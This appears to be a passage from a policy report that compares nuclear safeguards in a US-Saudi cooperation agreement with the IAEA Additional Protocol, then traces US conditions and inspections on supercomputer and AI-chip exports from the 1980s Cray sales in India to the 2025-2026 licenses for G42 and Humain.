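| Sampling | Environmental samples at covered sites | Samples at any location the agency names, and over wide areas if its board approves |
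| Undeclared locations | Consultation between the agency and the two governments | Access to resolve a question or inconsistency |

Grossi's comparison holds up well for what inspectors can do at a covered site. Saudi Arabia must also provide much more information than ordinary full-scope safeguards require. It must describe the use and contents of each building where the cooperation takes place, report its nuclear imports from the United States, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. It has 180 days to provide this information and must update it every year.

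The two arrangements differ mainly in where they apply. Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or related research done under the cooperation agreement must take place on a covered site. A plant that Saudi Arabia built by itself or bought from China would have only full-scope safeguards. The Arms Control Association also reads the text as excluding uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia does alone, which could leave the IAEA unsure how much ore the country has.

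The IAEA cannot yet use any of these powers. The two governments must make a formal request, and the IAEA's board must authorize the work, according to an agency statement reported by the Saudi news site Ajel. The board must approve the work before any nuclear cooperation begins, so Saudi Arabia cannot receive American reactors until then.

### A suspected workshop

Suppose that satellite photographs and a foreign company's sales records lead the IAEA to suspect that an undeclared workshop outside a Saudi town is making centrifuge parts. No American company has worked there. The example is hypothetical, and the Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations. But in 2020 the press reported a possible undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, and Saudi officials declined to comment.

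Under full-scope safeguards alone, Saudi Arabia would have to declare any uranium in the workshop. But centrifuge parts are not nuclear material, so it would not have to declare a workshop that holds no uranium. The IAEA could ask for an explanation or a voluntary visit, and Saudi Arabia could decline the visit.

The agency's last resort is a special inspection, which it can request when the information a state provides is not enough for it to do its job. Inspectors still need the state's agreement to enter a new location. If Saudi Arabia refused, the IAEA's board could declare access essential and urgent, and eventually report the country to the UN Security Council. When the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A less defiant state could still use the delay to empty the building before inspectors arrived.

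Under the new agreement, inspectors could arrive within 24 hours and take samples if the workshop stood on a covered site, but it does not. They could visit a covered site to check, for example, whether imported American equipment was still there. If that did not settle the matter, the United States and Saudi Arabia would have to consult the agency immediately on how to resolve it. The Arms Control Association takes this to mean that Saudi Arabia would not have to open the workshop.

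The agreement would still help indirectly. The IAEA could check its suspicions against the yearly reports and the ten-year plan. If the workshop turned out to be doing research that was part of the cooperation with the United States, Saudi Arabia would have broken the rule that such research take place on a covered site. Washington could then threaten to stop supplying Saudi Arabia, which might persuade the country to let inspectors in.

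Under the Additional Protocol, which covers the manufacture of centrifuge parts, Saudi Arabia would have had to declare the workshop. The IAEA would normally give the Saudi government a chance to explain and then ask for access in writing, with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors could take environmental samples there. If the samples did not resolve the question, they could look around the workshop and use radiation detectors. If Saudi Arabia could not provide access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or by other means.

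The Protocol would not guarantee an answer. Sampling is good at detecting traces of uranium, but it may find nothing in a workshop that has only cut metal. A government can also break the rules, as Iran did in 2020 when it was applying the Protocol but kept inspectors out of two locations for months. But the Protocol would require Saudi Arabia to provide access, so a refusal would itself count against it. Under the new agreement, Saudi Arabia could keep the workshop closed and claim to be following the rules.

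### The case for the agreement and the case against

The administration told Congress that the agreement contains "strong nonproliferation terms". Its officials say the special safeguards more than make up for the missing Protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that claim hard to judge in July, before the text was public. Wright said the agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", and the Saudi statement in World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* used nearly the same words.

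Wright defended the missing Protocol by claiming that only two US partners had accepted one. Menton points out that Wright seems to have confused the Protocol with the gold standard, and that only two partners lack a Protocol. The claim of "highest standards" is therefore hard to defend, since nearly every other partner accepts more inspection than Saudi Arabia will.

The administration has a better argument, which is that the United States will have a say in the Saudi program for decades if American companies build the reactors, and would lose it if Russia or China built them. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, supports part of this. A reactor maker stays involved in the customer's energy sector for a long time, and the United States asks more of its customers on non-proliferation than some other suppliers do.

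The Arms Control Association replies that Russia and China have not supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear energy. They may also have commercial reasons not to. Russia likes to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, and a customer that enriched its own uranium would need less of it. This argument is good on enrichment but weaker on reactors, which Russian and Chinese companies were already bidding to build.

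The association's main objection is that the new safeguards are designed to catch diversion from known plants, and that Iraq's secret program showed in the early 1990s why this is not enough. The hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) makes the same objection about undeclared sites, so the criticism does not come only from supporters of arms control. The association adds that Saudi staff could gain knowledge from a black-box plant, or that the government could seize the plant if relations broke down. War could also put the plant at risk. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of more than 1,200 attacks on Saudi Arabia by Iran and groups it backs between February and May 2026.

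Both organizations also worry about Iran, which has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face. American negotiators would find it harder to demand the Protocol or a 15-to-20-year enrichment ban from Iran after excusing Saudi Arabia from both.

The association says the United States would be disregarding the 2011 suppliers' guidelines if it transferred enrichment technology without the Protocol. Washington could try to use an exception in the guidelines that was written with Argentina and Brazil in mind but does not name them. The administration's public assessment does not address whether such a transfer would comply with the guidelines.

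The two sides disagree partly because they compare the agreement with different things. It gives inspectors more access than they would have to a Saudi program built by Russia or China under ordinary safeguards, but less than under an American agreement with the Protocol, and the lost access is in the place where a secret program would most likely be. Saudi Arabia had refused an agreement with the Protocol for years, so that option may not have been available. But the administration's case depends on Saudi Arabia buying most of its program from the United States, because whatever it buys elsewhere will not be on a covered site. The terms showing how firmly it has promised to do so are probably in the secret letters.

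### The Abraham Accords and the vote in Congress

On 23 July, the day after he announced the deal, Trump posted that it was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining the very respected and successful Abraham Accords". The UAE, Bahrain and other countries recognized Israel under these 2020 accords. The text that the two ministers had just signed does not mention the accords. The post surprised the Saudis, according to *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (Lee, Kim and Madhani, 2026).

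The demand reversed the bargain discussed under Biden, when Saudi Arabia had asked for nuclear cooperation as one of its conditions for recognizing Israel. Trump was now making recognition a condition of nuclear cooperation. As had happened to India at Tarapur, the supplier added a condition after the recipient had signed. The new condition had nothing to do with how Saudi Arabia would use a reactor.

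In July the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a prediction that the Saudis would call Trump's bluff by waiting, since the administration needed to complete the 90-day review in Congress. That is roughly what happened. The administration sent Congress the agreement in a letter dated 24 August, without adding the condition to the text, and its arrival appears in the Congressional Record for 27 August. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), Saudi officials avoided contradicting Trump and talked about business opportunities for American companies. White House officials still say that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins. Trump may be able to enforce this even after the agreement takes effect, because it does not require either government to make any particular sale.

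In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the agreement, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*. Senators Markey and Jeff Merkley followed with a Senate resolution on 15 October. Some Republicans also had doubts. John Kennedy said he was not comfortable with the deal, but added, "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway." John Barrasso warned that the deal could increase the risk of proliferation in the region.

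On 1 December, Markey and Merkley said they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next on a resolution to block the agreement, according to Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Reuters thought the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January, and Trump could veto it if it did. The agreement was not yet in force on 3 December, but AGSI expected it to take effect later that month. If the 90 days do not run out before this Congress ends, the administration will have to resubmit the agreement to the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

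Markey and Merkley say they will keep trying to stop the agreement or tighten its terms even if it takes effect. Congress could make export licenses depend on Saudi Arabia accepting the Protocol, much as it put conditions on licenses for China in 1985. Such a law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The UAE and South Korea

Once it takes effect, the Saudi agreement would very probably trigger the equal-terms clause in the UAE's 2009 agreement, because the UAE had to renounce enrichment and adopt the Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. The United States could argue that the UAE has lost nothing, since Washington has not yet allowed Saudi Arabia to enrich anything.

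Senator Jeff Merkley's office, in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), warns that the UAE "could opt out" of both requirements. This overstates the clause, which entitles the UAE only to consultations. If the UAE began enriching uranium without U.S. consent, the United States could end nuclear cooperation. Removing the Protocol from the 123 agreement would not end inspections either, because the UAE's separate agreement with the IAEA would stay in force.

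The UAE might ask for something less than the right to enrich, such as a joint study like Saudi Arabia's. This would give it equal standing without committing it to an expensive plant. The United States would find it awkward to refuse because it has already offered a study to Saudi Arabia, which has no reactors.

Trump's reversal on South Korean enrichment came eight months before the Saudi signing, so the Saudi terms cannot have caused it. But they could affect the talks that followed, because Korean negotiators can reasonably ask why they should get less than Saudi Arabia. South Korea has a large nuclear industry and an Additional Protocol in force, but its enrichment program is to use no American technology. Saudi Arabia has neither the industry nor the Protocol, yet its agreement leaves open an American-built enrichment plant.

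South Korea also has an interest as a seller, because its state utility, KEPCO, is one of the approved bidders for the two Saudi reactors. Under the new agreement, KEPCO may need both governments to name it a qualified supplier before it can win the contract.

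## Conditions on computer exports, 1986 to January 2025

### A Cray for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s India, which already kept inspectors out of much of its nuclear program, asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986), such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150. It could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. American officials worried that India would use it for defense work, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

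The United States at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and to have the right to make surprise inspections. India said both demands would infringe its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, the two governments reached a tentative agreement in which the United States reportedly dropped them.

India had also shown interest in a machine from Japan, its other possible supplier. But the United States and Japan had coordinated their terms, much as the nuclear exporters had done in London. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" that the two countries negotiated in 1984 for sales to almost all other countries. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced it less strictly.

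The final agreement came in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. India had wanted the XMP-24, a two-processor machine from the American company Cray Research. It got the single-processor XMP-14 for about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told parliament that the smaller model met India's needs and used the same kind of processor, and that the two governments would consult regularly about later exports (Rajya Sabha, 1987).

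India did not publicly present the conditions as a humiliation. The following March, a minister told parliament only that they related "essentially to the security and end-use" of the machine (Rajya Sabha, 1988). Gandhi wrote to President Reagan that the license reflected "mutual trust and confidence" and that he hoped for a quick upgrade (National Security Archive). The letter is weak evidence that he thought the terms fair, since he was about to visit Reagan and wanted more technology from him, but it does suggest that he expected the terms to improve.

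### The second Cray and the Param

The first Cray went to a weather forecasting center in Delhi. The Indian journalists Martin and Raghuram wrote in *Fray over Cray* (1996) that the computer had been under "direct US security" until 1994, and that the United States had barred its use in space and nuclear research. India had thus kept Americans from operating the computer but had apparently let American security staff guard it.

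The restrictions had some effect. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the Cray supercomputer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but were not let in. The Indian press complained of American highhandedness, while Cray cited the same reports as proof that its safeguards worked. *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a 1993 Washington Post article by Stuart Auerbach that describes both reactions.

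By then a second sale was failing. Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American agencies argued for two years over how to make sure that nobody used it for nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up waiting and withdrew in December 1992. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and opposed the sale, set out the Commerce Department's criteria for buyers in The Washington Post (1990). Among other things, a buyer had to belong to the NPT and have all its nuclear activities under international inspection, and India met neither condition. The United States was thus already asking for full-scope safeguards as a condition of selling a computer two years before the suppliers' meeting in Warsaw.

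India's government had meanwhile spent $10 million, about the price of the second Cray, on developing a supercomputer at home. Indian engineers built the Param by linking as many as 256 small, widely available computers. It sold for about $350,000, and by early 1993 it had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. India could use the Param for nuclear work and sell it to anyone. Homi Bhabha had argued in 1956 that inspection would reach only the countries that needed help, and the Param reduced India's need for such help.

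The Param's quality as a substitute is harder to judge. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, though far behind Cray's best machines. But buyers had to adapt their own software to it. An engineer who had helped move the weather center's forecasting program to the Param said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since gone to work for Cray's new owner, and the head of the Indian program disputed his account. By 1996 the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own machines after the American refusals, was planning to buy a Cray.

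An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the Bangalore sale "a horror story" that had hurt both trade and non-proliferation. Opponents of the sale answered, in Johnston's summary, that the delay had held back India's secret weapons work, and that no foreign rival had taken the business, since India had to build the machine itself. They have a point about the market, but their claim about weapons is difficult to check because nobody outside the program knew how much its designers needed a faster computer. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the institute in Bangalore already had an American supercomputer, which Digital Equipment Corporation had shipped in 1996, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

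### Safeguard plans on paper

For the more sensitive sales, the United States required the buyer to sign a security safeguard plan. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard terms as they stood in the 2000s. The buyer could use the computer only for approved activities, and could not upgrade it, move it or let anyone run programs on it remotely without American permission. Security staff had to watch it around the clock, remove any program that broke the license conditions, and keep at least two years of usage logs. American officials could inspect at short notice, read the logs, check who the users were, and analyze any program run on the machine.

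These powers went further in one respect than those of IAEA inspectors, who audit a plant's material but do not supervise its research. For most commercial buyers, however, the plan required only a signed certification. The license requirement depended on the computer's speed, which officials measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They kept raising the limits as ordinary computers got faster. In 1993 the United States still counted anything above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. From February 2000, civilian buyers in Russia and China could import machines of up to 20,000 MTOPS without a license.

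Raising the performance limit could remove a safeguard from a sale. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a computer whose sale American reviewers had voted against because it was going to a classified site closed to US personnel. When the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the computer no longer needed a security plan, and the sale could go ahead even though Americans still could not visit the site. Nuclear suppliers did not have this problem, because a kilogram of plutonium is as useful in a bomb now as it was in 1955.

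### The visits of 1998

From January 1996, exporters decided for themselves whether many of their customers were civilian. The government sorted countries into four tiers, with few controls on exports to close allies and a near-total ban on exports to states such as Iran and Iraq. Tier 3 covered 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the Gulf states. A company selling a mid-range computer to a Tier 3 country had to screen the buyer itself and keep records (GAO 1998).

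The weakness of this system soon became public. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had obtained computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The company had no export license for them. It said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science.

Congress responded that November by requiring exporters to notify the government of planned sales to Tier 3 countries. It also required the Commerce Department to carry out an end-use check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped there, whether or not it needed a license. Officials were to record the machine's serial number and location, ask who could reach it remotely, and look for signs of a military owner, such as security that seemed too strict for a business. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports the first year's results.

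| Buyer's country | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| UAE | 20 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 |
| All Tier 3 countries | 390 | 104 |

The Commerce Department rated all 104 completed checks as favorable. Another check, still unfinished, had found that a distributor might have sold two computers to a military user.

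China accounts for two-thirds of the missing visits. On grounds of sovereignty, it refused visits for anything shipped before June 1998, when the two governments reached an arrangement. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, describes China's terms. American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and American officials could attend only if invited. No check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. China could insist on inspection mostly by its own officials because it was by far the largest buyer in the group and the United States kept selling to it. India had been a small customer asking for an exceptional sale, and had to accept much less favorable terms.

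### What a visit could show

Johnson also raised a more basic objection, telling the Senate that the visits helped to detect and deter the physical movement of computers but "do not verify computer end use." Officials at the Department of Energy had told his auditors that a user could easily conceal what a machine was doing. Experts could find out by examining its internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive. The Commerce Department left most monitoring of the safeguard plans to the exporters, who had little reason to accuse their customers.

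Milhollin had doubted in 1990 that even experts could tell a computation's purpose by reading the program. A Brazilian aircraft maker that wanted American computing equipment was free to calculate the airflow around a fuselage, and the calculations for a missile are basically the same. An Israeli university could study nuclear fusion with computations that can also be used to design a hydrogen bomb. His argument applies to much of the misuse that inspectors were there to find, but not all of it, since some programs have few civilian uses.

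The visits had improved little by 2004, when GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined them for all kinds of dual-use goods, including computers. Commerce had checked about 6 percent of its recent licenses for countries of concern. In 62 cases its agents had given a favorable rating without seeing the item. Only 5 of the 25 companies the auditors visited had a copy of the license conditions they were supposed to follow, and one Indian company produced its sales contract when asked for the conditions. Commerce replied that GAO had overstated the visits' intended role, but its own guidance called them the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export.

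Despite all this, the export regulations still required a safeguard plan in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile. By then the most important computers were large clusters of AI chips.

### AI chips, 2022 and 2023

The first broad controls on AI chips took effect in stages in October 2022, when BIS (2022) required licenses to export the most powerful ones to China. The rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handled. It covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly.

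BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for link speed. It also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China or let Chinese companies use them. Nvidia had disclosed two months earlier that the government was already requiring licenses for some customers in the Middle East. Before these requirements, Gulf companies had bought the same chips without needing a U.S. license, which is relevant to the later argument about whether the new conditions were coercive.

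The license requirement gave BIS bargaining power, which it could use to set conditions on the buyer's other business as well as on the chips.

### Microsoft and G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the first large Gulf buyer to reorganize itself to get American chips. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. The company had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42, citing its chief executive's links to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies working on dual-use technology.

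G42 had begun to reduce its ties to China before that. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and that G42 would run its services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Rising Kashmir describes the sale of the Chinese holdings and G42's acceptance of American constraints as conditions of the investment.

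The two companies signed assurances on security and the responsible use of AI, which they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments and called the first of their kind. The assurances were meant for the governments, but much of the enforcement fell to Microsoft. According to Smith, if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, without having to rely on Emirati courts. The arrangement thus relied on the exporter by design, a practice GAO had criticized in 2000. Microsoft is probably better placed to enforce conditions than the old computer makers were, since it runs the cloud that G42 uses and can see who its customers are. It also has $1.5 billion at stake in G42's success.

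After the investment, each shipment of chips still needed a license. In late 2024 the United States approved exports to a data center in the UAE that Microsoft would operate. Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes and anyone on BIS's list of restricted parties. It later said that licenses granted under the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country.

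G42 got money, a partner and eventually hardware in return for giving up its Chinese suppliers and investments. No nuclear inspection agreement had required a buyer to cut such ties. The UAE's 123 agreement, for instance, left the country free to buy its reactors from South Korea.

### The 2024 data center program

Licensing each shipment separately was slow. In September 2024 BIS announced a program that would let approved data centers receive chips without individual licenses. It adapted a scheme for "validated end users", which had begun in 2007 for trusted companies in China. eWeek reported GAO's finding that companies in the 2007 scheme had agreed to possible on-site reviews, but that the Commerce Department had reached no agreement with China on conducting them.

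The new program worked in four steps.

1. **Application.** The data center's operator told BIS who its current and expected customers were, how it secured its buildings and networks, where it bought its equipment, and what ties it had to the governments or armed forces of countries under American arms embargoes.
2. **Review.** A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy studied the application, and officials could inspect the site before approval. The United States could also seek assurances from the host government. The committee had to agree unanimously.
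3. **Supply.** BIS published the approved company's name, the sites and the goods it could receive. Exporters could then ship those goods without individual licenses.
4. **Reporting.** The operator had to send in reports twice a year, keep records, and admit American officials for further reviews. A majority of the committee could withdraw the approval.

Unlike the 1998 visits, the program did much of its checking at the start, while the buyer was still seeking approval. Customer lists also give an inspector more information than serial numbers do, but little about what each customer computes. BIS had announced no approvals under the program by January 2025, when it made the program part of a much larger set of rules.

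### The diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which soon became known as the diffusion rule. It extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world but exempted some buyers. It also required licenses to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models.

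The rule put countries in three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there almost freely. The bottom tier held China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, where buyers could expect to be refused. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

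A middle-tier country could receive a total of about 50,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 from 2025 to 2027. BIS wrote this cap as 790 million units of the same performance score it had used since 2022, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Several routes led around the cap:

- A buyer could take up to about 1,700 such chips a year without a license, and these did not count toward its country's total.
- A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could have the cap doubled.
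- A company based in the middle tier could apply to become a "national" validated end user, and receive up to about 320,000 chips in a country over two years.
- A company based in the top tier could apply for "universal" status and build data centers in most of the world without asking each time.

A company with universal status could keep at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. If Microsoft had a million H100s, for example, it could place up to 70,000 in the UAE. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. G42 could not apply for universal status because its headquarters were in Abu Dhabi.

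Companies with either status had to meet detailed security standards, including those the US government sets for cloud services that hold its sensitive data. They had to control access to the chips and limit their reliance on Chinese equipment. The 2024 program's reports and on-site reviews continued.

### The middle tier's response

The European Union objected on the day the rule came out. Ten of its members were in the top tier and 17, including Poland, Austria, Greece and Portugal, were in the middle. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The ranking also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely between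 members. A company could have put chips in a German data center without a cap, but the same chips a few kilometers away in Poland would have counted toward Poland's limit.

Poland is a NATO member that hosts American troops, and its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticized the decision and said his government would try to get it changed. Switzerland also raised its classification with the US government. India seems to have preferred to bargain. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump announced a plan to remove obstacles to building American AI infrastructure in India.

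Companies that stood to lose sales reinforced these complaints. Nvidia attacked the rule before it was published. Smith wrote in February that Microsoft's customers in middle-tier countries now worried about getting enough chips and might turn to China. Microsoft had a less obvious reason to object than Nvidia, since it could expect to qualify for universal status, but it wanted to build more in those countries than the rule allowed.

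Most of the public criticism was about how countries were ranked and how many chips they could buy, and few governments complained about the site reviews or the security standards. They may have found inspection tolerable, or the caps may simply have been going to hurt them sooner. The rule never got as far as forcing a government to accept an inspector or go without chips, and the complaints came while Washington was still inviting comments, when every government had a reason to sound aggrieved. Still, allies with no record of diverting American technology objected to being ranked below their neighbors, much as Turkey had objected in the nuclear suppliers' talks to possible treatment as a Middle Eastern risk, and Jordan to rules for one region.

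On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The Trump administration was criticizing its predecessor's work and had commercial reasons to want more sales, but it was also conceding the point the Europeans had made in January. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a tour on which he would announce new chip deals with the Saudis and the UAE.

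## AI chip sales to the Gulf, May 2025 to December 2026

The license requirement that had covered the Gulf states since 2023 stayed in force after BIS dropped the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025. President Trump announced large chip sales on his tour of the region that week, but each sale still needed a license from the Commerce Department, which could attach conditions.

### The announcements of May 2025

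In Saudi Arabia, American technology companies announced deals with Humain, a state-backed AI company that the crown prince had just launched. Humain has advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). One executive based in the kingdom said the Gulf would be the "third epicenter" of AI, after the United States and China.

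The Emirati announcement gave more detail on conditions. On 15 May Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would start at one gigawatt of power and eventually draw five. G42 would build it. American companies would operate the data centers, and the computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments also promised better "know your customer" checks, in which a provider confirms who is renting its machines. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology."

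Those guarantees are not public. The text in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) is four short paragraphs. It mentions "robust US security standards" without defining them and sets up a working group to monitor progress.

The White House said the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE," according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. If the UAE finishes the five-gigawatt campus, it will therefore have to back at least five gigawatts in the United States. Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a number that the Commerce Department's announcement did not include.

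Over the following year, the investment promise seems to have delayed sales at least as much as security concerns did. It is not a verification condition, because it doesn't help the supplier find out where a chip is or who uses it.

### Licenses for American companies first

The United States approved the first licenses under the May agreement in October 2025, nearly five months later. They allowed exports of Nvidia chips to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that approval came after the UAE had agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States in return. American law keeps export licenses confidential, so the conditions of these licenses did not become public.

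G42 received nothing in this round, as Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025) also noted. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that its security measures were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions." The company had won licenses under President Biden with those measures. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, had traveled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask for more.

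In Semafor's view, G42 had few upgrades left to offer because its protocols already met industry standards. If so, accepting more inspection would not have got it the chips sooner. The risk analyst Rachel Ziemba thought the delay might come from "bandwidth issues" in the administration. Just Security instead points to the UAE's investment pledges, citing reports that the Commerce Department authorized sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill them. Officials also had security worries, including G42's reported ties to Huawei, so the delay probably had several causes and is poor evidence that Washington found G42's safeguards inadequate.

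### Up to 35,000 chips each

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. This time the Gulf companies would buy chips themselves, in addition to hosting American companies that buy them.

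G42 had earlier asked for 100,000 chips a year. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 chips would provide about 70 megawatts. Just Security gives a figure of 100 megawatts. By either estimate, the chips would provide a small part of the first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests the details were not yet settled when the department announced the sale. The Middle East Institute asked the department to publish the requirements, mainly so that chip makers and data center operators could plan. Publication would also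 have let outsiders see whether Humain accepted the same terms as G42.

The best public information on such terms comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. KAUST runs Shaheen III, whose section of AI chips is the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East. The export license for those chips required controls on AI models, screening of end uses, and rules for handling data. KAUST met these terms partly by giving new duties to a committee that had reviewed research computing since 2009. The Commerce Department also approved the American firm Alvarez & Marsal as the site's outside security consultant, and the firm describes the arrangement in *Verifying the Stack* (2026).

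The consultant is a new kind of inspector, a private company that sells compliance advice. The firm wants the United States to make such consultants a regular part of large chip sales, and discloses that it would benefit. It leaves open who should accredit them and how to control their conflicts of interest. Its staff also helped design G42's system while working for another firm, so its praise for both projects deserves somewhat less weight.

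The chips arrived slowly. Humain received at least some in December 2025. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

### G42's compliance system

G42 keeps its licensed American chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and equipment for the data centers that house them. In its press release on the November approval (Medianet, 2025), the company said the system had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Most of what is known about the system comes from G42.

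The first layer controls who can use the chips or enter the sites. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. Screening a customer means checking its owners as well as its name, because a Chinese company could rent access to the chips through a subsidiary in a third country.

A second layer of security covers the equipment around the chips. Semafor reports that G42 built the data centers with hardware made only in Western countries, so that attackers could not get in through a Chinese component. The computing equipment is physically separate from the cameras and the cooling system, which an attacker might otherwise use to reach the servers.

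G42 also tracks the load on the machines, and an unusual rise might show that a customer is training a model large enough to worry American officials. G42 learns more from this than American officials could learn from their visits to computers in the 1990s, but load readings don't show what the chips are being used for.

Location checks came later. After the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, G42 announced that it would build a continuous record of where each regulated chip was, who controlled it and what use it was approved for. A server in a known place can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. G42 also planned to track use with cryptographic records that would be hard to falsify. Jacob Helberg,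 a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

G42 described these last features as intentions. Alvarez & Marsal wrote in July 2026 that G42 was operating under the new framework, so at least part of it presumably exists by now. The firm also says the controls needed at any large site with licensed American chips include periodic hardware counts and documents tracing each item from the factory.

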